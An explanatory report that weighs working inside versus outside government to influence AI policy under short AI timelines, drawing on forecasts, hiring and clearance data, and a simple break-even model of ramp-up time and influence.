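# Working Inside Government or Outside It to Influence AI Policy When Time Is Short

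## What are the two routes, and what is a short timeline?

People who want to influence government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) can work inside government or outside it. The inside route is paid work in an agency, a legislature, a head of government's office or a state government. The outside route is work that aims to influence government from a think tank, an advocacy group, an AI company or a news organisation. In most policy fields, people choose based on temperament, pay and luck, and many switch more than once. In AI policy, the choice has become an argument about time, because some of the people involved expect AI that can do most skilled work within a few years. By then, a newcomer to government may still not have a post with any authority. One side favours outside work because it can reach officials within months. The other side answers that only people who already hold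 office can act when the decisions come. The same argument applies whether someone wants strict regulation of AI or none.

### The jobs

Many frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable models, are American, and much of the career advice is about Washington. *The US AI policy landscape*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the jobs there in detail. 80,000 Hours writes for readers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, but its account of the institutions is useful to anyone.

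The Executive Office of the President, usually called "the White House", has about 2,000 staff in more than 20 offices. Roughly a tenth are political appointees, whom the president picks and who usually leave when the president does. The rest are career civil servants, hired on merit, who normally stay when the administration changes. Below the White House, the federal departments carry out laws and orders. Two offices in the Commerce Department matter a good deal for AI: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 journalists were calling it CAISSI.

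In Congress, staff in a member's personal office handle constituents' problems and many policy subjects. Committee staff specialise and do more of the bill-writing. Committee jobs are harder to get, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, and a common path is to start in the office of a member who cares about AI and move to a committee later. State governments have smaller staffs and fewer technical experts, so one capable hire can have a large influence.

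On the outside route, think tanks produce research and proposals and brief officials on them. New administrations also fill many political posts from think tanks that share their outlook. Advocacy groups lobby more, by meeting lawmakers or getting constituents to call them. AI companies' policy staff also lobby, and they know about their employer's models before release. Journalists seldom promote bills, but their stories can force officials to answer for their actions.

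### Formal and informal power

Formal power is legal authority. Congress passes laws and sets a federal budget of about $6 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a chip sale, the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company, and the Defense Department can decide whether to buy an autonomous weapon. Informal power is the ability to influence such decisions without the authority to make them, such as by setting the agenda, making the argument, getting agencies to coordinate, or giving advice that an official trusts.

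Nobody on the outside route has formal power, and many people inside government have little. 80,000 Hours points out that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has brought agencies together to work on ways of evaluating AI, even though it doesn't control the money. A congressional aide has daily access to someone with a vote despite not having one, and busy politicians defer to staff they trust on subjects they have no time to learn.

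Outsiders have to earn that access and can lose it. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, told 80,000 Hours that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged by whether their policies are implemented. That standard is harsh, since most congressional staffers would fail it too.

### From an idea to an order or a law

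Suppose someone thinks companies should report safety tests to the government before releasing a powerful model. An idea like this usually starts as a short memo. The author, who may work at a think tank, a company or an agency, takes it to staff in the White House or on a congressional committee.

If the president already has the legal authority, White House staff can draft an executive order, which is a written directive to the agencies. The agencies comment on the draft, government lawyers check it, and the president signs it. This can happen very quickly, as when President George W. Bush signed an order freezing the assets of designated terrorist organisations 12 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But an order cannot override a statute, and the next president can revoke it.

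New money, new agencies and lasting duties on companies generally need a statute. A member of Congress introduces a bill, a committee amends it and votes, both chambers pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. Most bills fail. Proposals that succeed are often attached to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation act. An agency then has to turn the text into rules, forms and inspections, and 80,000 Hours argues that this last stage is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas. Outsiders can write the first memo and comment at every later stage, but officials and their staff control the wording.

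States can be quicker, because one party often controls the whole legislature. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. State work is vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. That December, the president issued an order aimed at weakening such laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

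A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers usually settle policy among themselves, and civil servants and a small group of political advisers are closest to those decisions. Ministers can also act without a statute, as they did in 2023 when they set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which began testing models that developers voluntarily gave it access to. In the EU, the European Commission drafts nearly all legislation, and the European Parliament and the member states' ministers then amend it and vote. This process is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the act did not enter into force until August 2024, and many of its duties were due to start later.

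### Policy windows

None of these procedures runs at a steady speed. A proposal can be ignored for ten years and then become law in a month. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which is based largely on interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. Kingdon described three streams that develop more or less separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists refine, and politics (elections, public mood and changes of personnel). When the three come together, a policy window opens, a brief period in which an issue has officials' attention and a change in policy becomes possible. People with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can then present it as a solution to a current problem. They may work in government or outside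 it.

The USA PATRIOT Act is the usual example. Congress passed it about six weeks after September 11, 2001, and it greatly widened the government's surveillance powers. The Justice Department had already wanted several of its provisions for years, and the attacks brought them enough attention and votes to pass.

Policy windows are hard to predict, so people have to prepare before one opens. 80,000 Hours lists the chance to act during a window among the main attractions of a government job. Its guide to the policy landscape illustrates the value of preparation with biosecurity specialists who became trusted advisers almost overnight when COVID-19 arrived. But people can build that kind of expertise at a university or think tank as well as in a government agency.

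### How fast AI is moving

A short timeline is the expectation that AI able to automate AI research or most skilled work will arrive within about one to four years. The definition lists AI research separately because AI that can do it could speed up its own improvement, and might then quickly become able to automate other kinds of work.

The best-known measurement of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the definition and a long list of cautions. An eight-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. It does not mean that the model works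 alone for eight hours or that it can do an experienced employee's day of work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

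METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double looks reliable, but its estimates of the horizons themselves look less so. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

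A bigger doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam reported that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So there is good evidence of very fast progress on well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will automate whole jobs.

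### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is near the early end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is one of the things people in AI policy are arguing about.

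These dates have moved a lot within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main cause of the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

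The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), reports far later dates. It set a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defining it as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047.

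The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Automating AI research is a narrower task than beating professionals in every desk job. But the two groups also disagree when their questions are similar, since the AI Futures Project's forecast for all white-collar work is close to what the institute asked about.

The recent record counts against the later dates. In October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the institute's panel, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI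 seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Forecasters did better on the economy, which matters here because the forecasts in dispute are about work. Most had rightly expected no large effect on output or employment yet.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that picking a side is the wrong response. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written in the first half of 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. This is not a short timeline in the sense used here, but someone who holds Ord's view still has to plan for one, because he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

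### A career with few years to pay off

Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs attainable. The standard advice for a young person in policy is to build it first and use it later. An intern in Congress mostly answers the phone, but learns how the place works and meets people who will be running committees in ten years. Two years of that are a small part of a thirty-year career. But if the decisions that matter fall within the next three years, those two years are most of the time the intern has to influence them.

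80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer from early in the current wave of short forecasts, argues that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is probably worthwhile. If every year counts equally, this is true only when the whole period, including the year of preparation, lasts longer than about four years and four months. The primer assumes that good opportunities continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, which makes the period 4 to 15 years. Anyone who expects the important choices to be over within four years should not spend one of them preparing.

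The same calculation applies to choosing a route. Each route has a ramp-up time, the months between starting on it and first being able to affect a decision. Forethought lists rising through the ranks of government, completing a PhD and founding a research field among the projects that produce results only after some years. For people who expect the next three to five years to be decisive, 80,000 Hours suggests quicker ways into government, such as a short master's degree instead of a doctorate, a fellowship that places people in government, or a job on a congressional staff, which often requires only a bachelor's degree.

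## How does timing decide which route is worth more?

The main reason to prefer outside work on a short timeline is that it takes less time to start. Someone with a good idea about chip exports can email it to a congressional aide next week, but becoming that aide means waiting for a vacancy, getting the job, and then earning the boss's trust. If the important decisions are close, they may be made before the new aide has any influence. But a memo has no effect until someone with power reads it, and in an emergency that person may talk only to colleagues already inside government.

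### The two arguments

The argument for the outside route has four premises:

1. The AI policy decisions that matter most will come within a few years.
2. A newcomer to government will spend much of that time getting a job and then reaching a position from which they can affect a decision.
3. A newcomer outside can start sooner, because nobody has to appoint them before they publish research, brief officials or break a story.
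4. Decisions in the early part of the period matter too, either for themselves or because they limit what officials can do later.

It follows that the outsider may have more influence in total, even with less of it in any given month.

The argument for the inside route also starts from the premise that the decisions are close. It adds three more:

1. A few decisions, made in brief policy windows, will have most of the effect.
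2. In those windows officials will act within days or hours, and will rely on people who already have authority, access or a security clearance.
3. Nobody can get these things after the window has opened. A clearance alone can take more than a year.

So anyone who wants to affect those decisions should already hold a post, even if they achieve little in the two years before the window.

Four months is enough time for an outsider to get a hearing, but 13 days mostly isn't, unless the president already knows the outsider. In 1906, Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair, a novelist and journalist with no government post, published *The Jungle*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which 80,000 Hours uses to illustrate the president's powers, John F. Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine and negotiated directly with Nikita Khrushchev over 13 days, without convening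 Congress to debate the response. He did consult Dean Acheson, who had left office as secretary of state nine years earlier.

Career advisers in AI policy mostly stop short of both conclusions. 80,000 Hours comes closest to the inside argument. It says the White House is one of the few places in government that could respond to a fast-moving AI crisis within hours, and it warns that people who switch to an issue only when a window opens may be too late. But its general advice is to build career capital first, and it means the faster paths mainly for people on short timelines.

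80,000 Hours' February 2026 newsletter, *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, says that most entry-level policy jobs won't focus on AI but are still worth taking for the contacts and experience. It also advises people who expect key decisions in the next few years to avoid long prerequisites such as PhDs. These two pieces of advice don't fit together perfectly. A first job on farm subsidies is reasonable for someone with ten years to work with, but it could easily use up half the time available to someone who expects the decisions by 2029.

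The AI Futures Project has some of the shortest forecasts in the field, but it doesn't advise everyone to work outside government. The project's *What you can do about AI 2027* recommends acting "with urgency but not certainty". It lists the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in government, alongside fellowships in policy research and AI journalism, without ranking them. It also suggests that people who can't contribute yet consider preparing in case AGI arrives after 2027.

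### Preparing for someone else's meeting

Outsiders can respond to the inside argument that they can do the thinking beforehand and hand it over when officials ask. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy development at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has been looking for research fellows to do this. One of his suggested projects starts from a scenario in which the president, newly alarmed about superintelligence, summons the heads of the AI companies and his top national security advisers to an emergency meeting. A fellow would prepare answers to two or three of the questions likely to come up, such as how far ahead or behind China is.

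Half the guests at this imaginary meeting work outside government. Company chief executives have no formal power over policy, but the president would want them there because they know things about their own models that officials don't. So although only officials can sign the order, anyone they already know and trust may influence what it contains.

Anthropic, an AI company and one of the outside groups, has followed a similar strategy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He said that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore concentrated on policies that keep options open or allow a fast reaction later, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He thought these policies were not enough,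 and that advocates had settled for them because nothing more seemed possible.

After the congressional elections of November 2026, Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, again argued for preparing early. He thinks a meaningful slowdown in AI development will probably require another alarming incident. He wants people to work out proposals now because what officials do then will depend on which ideas are already available.

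If Wiblin is right, an outsider can influence a decision without attending the meeting where it is made, but only if someone there has read the proposal, remembers it and likes it. An outsider who spends two years on an excellent plan may find that the official who understood it has left. The case for working inside government is strongest here, because an insider can present the plan at the meeting and defend it when somebody objects.

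### A simple model

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement about timing easier to see. The numbers in the following model are made up for illustration, and later sections discuss what the real ones might be.

Call the horizon *H*, the number of months from now until influence on AI policy stops being worth much. Call the ramp-up time *r*, and the influence per month once in place *k*. The value of a route is then

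*V* = (*H* − *r*) × *k*

and it is zero if the horizon ends before the ramp-up does. A unit of influence can be whatever an established outsider achieves in a month.

Suppose that the outside route takes 6 months and then gives 1 unit a month. The inside route takes 24 months and then gives 3 units a month, because an official with a real job to do is closer to the decisions. The two routes are equal when

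3 × (*H* − 24) = 1 × (*H* − 6)

which gives 2*H* = 66, or *H* = 33 months. At that point each route has produced 27 units. With a shorter horizon the outside route is better, and with a longer one the inside route is better.

Someone who started in December 2026 would reach the 33-month mark in September 2029. On these numbers, working inside government is the better choice for someone who expects five useful years but not for someone who expects two, because the ramp-up would take up both years.

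Someone who starts in January 2027 and needs 24 months will be ready in January 2029, when a new US presidential term begins. A political appointee might be leaving then, though a career civil servant would normally stay on.

The break-even point has a general form, which shows what it depends on. If *m* is the insider's monthly influence divided by the outsider's, then

break-even = inside ramp-up + (inside ramp-up − outside ramp-up) ÷ (*m* − 1)

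With the numbers above, this is 24 + 18 ÷ 2 = 33 months. The insider must first finish ramping up, then make up the outsider's 18-month head start by gaining 2 units a month. If *m* is 1 or less, the insider never catches up.

The result is very sensitive to the inside ramp-up. Shortening it from 24 months to 12 lowers the break-even to 15 months, because the insider starts earlier and the outsider has built a smaller lead by then. Lengthening it to 36 months raises the break-even to 51 months. Disagreeing about whether it takes one year or three to get established in government is therefore enough to reverse the recommendation for almost anyone with a short timeline.

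Some people also need preparation before they can start either route. 80,000 Hours suggests in its primer on AGI that people with some work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. People at the start of their careers who can't immediately get an entry-level job or fellowship may need one to three years. In the model, adding two years of preparation to both routes moves the break-even point from 33 months to 57, and neither route produces anything for the first 30 months.

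People who already work in government have no ramp-up left, so by leaving they would immediately give up 3 units a month to gain 1 unit a month after a delay. On these numbers, they should stay at any time horizon. Advice for graduates on whether to join an agency is therefore of very little use to officials deciding whether to leave one.

### When insiders lose their jobs

Insiders can also lose their influence after they get it. A new administration replaces its predecessor's appointees, a budget cut closes an office, or a minister who has lost patience moves an adviser somewhere harmless. The model can include this by lowering the insider's expected influence. If removals halve it, from 3 units a month to 1.5, the break-even moves from 33 months to 60:

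1.5 × (60 − 24) = 54, and 1 × (60 − 6) = 54

The effect is large because the insider now gains only half a unit a month on the outsider, who still has an 18-month head start.

| Horizon (months) | Outside | Inside | Inside, with influence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| 36 | 30 | 36 | 18 |
| 48 | 42 | 72 | 36 |
| 60 | 54 | 108 | 54 |
| 72 | 66 | 144 | 72 |

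For horizons between 33 and 60 months, which cover much of the range that people in AI policy argue about, the better route depends on how secure the government job is.

Outsiders have setbacks too. Funders leave, and an advocacy group can suddenly lose access if its allies lose an election. If such losses cut expected influence by the same proportion on both routes, the break-even point doesn't change. The 60-month figure applies only if insiders face an extra risk that outsiders don't.

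### When the months are not equal

So far this report has treated every month as equally valuable. People usually think about a long career in much the same way, expecting to do a bit of useful work each year and somewhat more as they become senior. Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests instead that most months matter little and a few matter enormously. If governments decide late in a short timeline what to do about AI that can automate its own development, a month at the end could be worth far more than a month at the beginning.

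Over a horizon of 30 months, if every month counts equally, the outside route is ahead by 24 units to 18. If the last 6 months count three times as much as the others, the inside route is well ahead. The insider is in place for exactly those months and earns 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 units. The outsider has 18 ordinary months worth 1 unit each and 6 important ones worth 3 each, for a total of 36.

The two routes are already level, at 27 units each, when the last 6 months count one and a half times as much as the rest, which is a modest extra weight for a crisis. If removals have halved the insider's influence, though, the outsider leads 36 to 27 even with triple weighting, and the final months would have to count six times as much as the rest for the inside route to draw level.

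The timing of the window matters as much as its weight. If the six important months instead fall in the second half of the second year, still within a 30-month horizon, the outsider again scores 36 (18 ordinary months plus 6 × 3), while the insider, still ramping up during the window, gets only the ordinary 18. Anyone who takes the inside route to be useful in a crisis is therefore also betting that the crisis will come after they have ramped up.

 

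So far, the calculation has kept the outsider's monthly influence constant and only given more weight to the months in the window. Both sides would object to this. On the strict inside view, an outsider has no influence once the crisis starts, which cuts their total with a late window from 36 to 18. Wildeford and Wiblin hope for the opposite, that officials will suddenly want the proposals they used to ignore. If an outsider's monthly influence doubles during those six months, their total rises to 54, equal to the insider's. Much of the disagreement about the two routes is over which of these happens more often.

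### How long is the horizon?

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Benjamin Todd said people should plan around when they will be able to have the biggest impact, rather than the date when AGI arrives. For someone focused on AI, that is probably the years immediately before and after AGI, though there could still be useful things to do 10 or 15 years later if change is slow. He thought everyone should plan over at least five or ten years.

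The choice of route depends heavily on the time horizon. With a three-year horizon, the inside route is barely ahead in the model, by 36 units to 30, and any serious risk of removal puts it behind. With a ten-year horizon, it is far ahead even if removals halve its influence. So someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project about when AGI will arrive, and with Todd about how long useful work continues afterwards, could sensibly apply for a civil service job.

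The opposite assumption is that only work finished before AGI counts, because AI systems will do the rest or because the important choices will already be fixed. Nobody has good evidence about which assumption is right. The answer may also differ between the routes, because an AI that writes excellent policy memos could more easily replace a think tank analyst than a committee chair with a vote.

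Todd also said in the interview that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. But a 20% gain takes six years, including the year of training, to make up for the work missed during training. With a five-year horizon, the gain would have to be at least 25%. Todd added that people can often improve by more than 20%, citing policy careers, which he said people can often enter within a year.

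On an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded the same month, he applied this reasoning to government. He guessed that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. A long wait can therefore be rational. If those ten years make a person ten times as influential, a month of work at the end is worth more than a month now as long as the opportunities by then are more than a tenth as good.

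A person's impact in a given year is the product of their ability to help and the leverage of AI work at that time. Todd described ability as rising over time and leverage as falling, and said that the best year for impact is where the two curves cross. But the curves are in different units, so the crossing point depends on the scale and can't identify the best year. The product peaks when ability is growing, in percentage terms, as fast as leverage is shrinking. Ability grows quickly early in a career and slowly later, so the peak comes later for a student than for a deputy director.

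He says younger people should generally aim at scenarios somewhat longer than the shortest ones, because they have the most to gain from building career capital. Established people have less to gain from it, so they can concentrate on the short scenarios.

### Should people bet on the short scenario?

Some people accept that AGI may be ten years away but plan as if it were three. They argue that extra effort does the most good if AGI arrives soon, because fewer people will have prepared and the risks are higher. If they are right, even someone who thinks a short timeline is fairly unlikely should choose the route that works best in it, which will often be working outside government.

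Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) takes issue with this. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and sets aside how likely each one is. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be correct. For people trying to prevent AI from taking over, that is

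leverage = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

People who favour betting on short timelines usually focus on how much risk they can reduce. Forethought adds that the value of the future may also differ between timelines. It estimates that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes a handful of people more likely to gain extreme power. It also estimates that such a future is worth 55–90% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by 2045.

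The 30–50% figure is how much more someone would need to reduce the risk of takeover on the 2027 timeline than on the 2035 timeline for their work to be equally valuable. For example, someone who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. The figure is not a probability, and it doesn't measure how much more influence people have on either timeline.

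Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately meet this condition, and thinks they should focus on the shorter timeline. Funders probably don't meet it, because it is hard to spend large sums both quickly and well. A student who wants to join the government is in a worse position than either. By December 2026 the 2027 scenario was only about a year away, and someone still applying when the decisions are made has no leverage over them.

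Among Forethought's other examples, supporting candidates for state or junior national office looks better on the 2035 and 2045 timelines, because politicians need time to rise to higher office. Writing detailed plans that use existing techniques looks best on the 2027 timeline. An outsider can write such plans straight away, but so can an official in the right office.

Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The percentages depend on judgements about China and concentrated power that many readers would dispute. They also apply only to people trying to prevent AI takeover. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Forethought thinks timelines of more than ten years probably offer the most leverage. Someone who wants lighter regulation would need to work out their own figures, but would still have to ask how much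 they could change on each timeline and how much that change would be worth.

### Spreading the bets

Toby Ord objects to choosing a single timeline for everyone. In his essay for Forethought, he uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He estimates a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Since people's best option is often several times better than their second best, a loss of a fifth usually won't change their choice.

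The same calculation works for a career in government that takes five years to produce results. The chance of being too late matters little to someone who shares Ord's forecast. But if someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive first, the career keeps only 20% of its value and would have to be five times as good as the quick alternative to be worth choosing. Ord also accounts for work on AI being more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick options. Overall, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time.

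A longer timeline also reduces the value of some of what insiders and lobbyists acquire. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will come in the presidential term after next, perhaps with different companies in the lead. Contacts in the present White House may not be worth much by then, though general knowledge of how an agency works should last longer. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge.

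In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete, being more neglected, and dealing with the period when society is least prepared. But he rejected the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather some people specialise in the early scenarios and others in the late ones, so that the group as a whole has a balanced portfolio.

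A funder or a movement can hold a portfolio more easily than a person can. One person cannot spend the next five years both rising through the Commerce Department and running a think tank. Ord's argument gives that person a reason to look at what everyone else is doing, though it doesn't settle which route to choose. If most people with the same aims have gone to think tanks because they expect AGI soon, the next person may add more by joining an agency, while a think tank may be the better choice if everyone is applying for government fellowships.

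### What the evidence has to supply

Knowing four quantities would settle much of this argument for a particular person. One is the ramp-up time on each route, measured up to when the person can first affect a decision, not just to their start date. A new analyst who can't get a meeting is still ramping up, whether they work for a think tank or the Treasury.

The chance of being in place covers everything that might keep someone from holding a useful position when a decision comes, such as never getting the job or losing it. If only half the people who seek a government post are in one at the right time, the effect is the same as halving the insider's influence in the model, and the break-even is again 60 months.

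The influence a person would have once in position is the hardest factor to measure. The model's ratio of three to one is arbitrary. Averages may also mislead, because one adviser to a president may matter more than a hundred junior officials, so a person choosing a route needs to know about the jobs they could realistically get.

The comparison also depends on counterfactual influence, the difference a person makes compared with whoever would otherwise have held the role. Government posts usually get filled. If the next candidate for the insider's job would have achieved 80% as much, the insider adds only 0.6 of their 3 units a month. An outsider who starts a project that nobody else would have started adds the full 1 unit, so the inside route never catches up. But if the next candidate has the opposite aims and would have used the same 3 units to push policy the other way, taking the job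 makes a difference of 6 units a month, and the break-even falls to less than 28 months.

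## How long does it take to gain influence inside government?

The US federal government takes an average of 101 days to fill a job. The Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) sets a target of 80 days. Meeting it would let new officials start three weeks sooner, but would barely shorten the time they need to gain influence, because most of that time comes before they get a job offer or after they start work.

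### Getting hired

The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the 101 days into 55 from a manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day. The count starts with the manager's request, so a successful applicant enters the process partway through. But the official average leaves out failed applications, and someone who applies for five posts and gets only the last one may wait a year.

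AI specialists also have trouble standing out. According to the federation, 90% of job announcements open to the public used only a self-rating questionnaire and a personnel office's résumé review to assess applicants. 80,000 Hours calls agency hiring slow and opaque and says applicants often wait months to hear anything.

The average dates from the 2024 fiscal year, before the Trump administration froze hiring and pushed many employees out. OPM has since started recruiting again. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was promoting shared job postings and technology recruitment programmes that the Biden administration had also used. By August, OPM wanted at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at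 the center* (Newhouse, 2026). That should help young engineers, though most of these jobs involve building and running government technology rather than deciding what the government does about AI.

### Security clearances

Most White House jobs need a security clearance, as do many jobs in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Some clearances still take more than a year, as the inside argument assumes, but recent averages are much shorter. In January to March 2026, high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took about 148 days from start to finish. Moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, took about 85. These figures are from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. Six months earlier, the high-risk average was 220 days.

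Those averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so they are a poor guide for applicants with complicated foreign ties or a history of drug use. When the council began counting every case in spring 2026, the average time for a high-risk background investigation, which is only one stage of the process, rose from 67 days to 82. The improvement may not last, because the number of unfinished investigations has started rising again. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that Top Secret cases took longer and longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

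Employees of defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, put the wait for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance at 243 days. More than half of that was adjudication, when officials review the completed investigation and decide whether to grant the clearance.

Most new officials can start work before the full investigation is finished, once the agency has made a preliminary decision based on fingerprints, forms and a few quick checks. In spring 2026 the preliminary decision took about 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, though only about half of agencies had recently supplied data.

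Security clearances are less of an obstacle to taking a government job than the inside argument suggests, but in an emergency they are as much of an obstacle as it claims. A new official without full access can write memos about chip exports but may have to leave the room during intelligence briefings. Five months is also too long to wait for a clearance when the president wants to consult an outsider within days.

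### From answering phones to writing policy

In Congress, a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years, according to 80,000 Hours. An intern is usually promoted first to staff assistant, who runs the front desk, and then to legislative correspondent, who drafts replies to constituents. The next step is legislative assistant, who advises the member on a set of subjects and prepares them for votes. A lawyer or an engineer with some experience can sometimes skip the first two jobs.

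People who do well take two to three years to gain influence inside government. The model in the previous section assumed 24 months for the inside route, which is the low end of that range.

Sceptics of the inside route say that even this is too optimistic, because most junior staff don't work on AI or influence decisions. A new analyst at the Commerce Department, for example, may spend two years on procurement forms. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, and generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. Its older guide, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), used a very simple model to estimate that an official in Washington spends an average of 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers. That is less than two and a half years of a 40-year career,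 and most officials never reach that tier.

Junior congressional staff can gain influence quickly because their offices are small and cover many subjects. A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, and several of them handle constituents' problems, scheduling or the press. That leaves perhaps three or four people to cover everything from farm subsidies to nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours describes these portfolios as a mile wide, and staff get them early in their careers. A 26-year-old may therefore be the only person in the office who has read an AI bill, and the member may well vote the way that person suggests.

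This reply works for Congress and state legislatures, but not for the analyst at Commerce, who has several layers of managers. A wide portfolio also limits the assistant, who may spend only half a day a week on AI if it is one of ten issues. Influence depends on the office too. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours ranks the Senate above the House, committees above personal offices, and the majority party above the minority. Some offices let junior staff write legislation, while others are strictly hierarchical, and the only way to find out is to ask people who have worked there.

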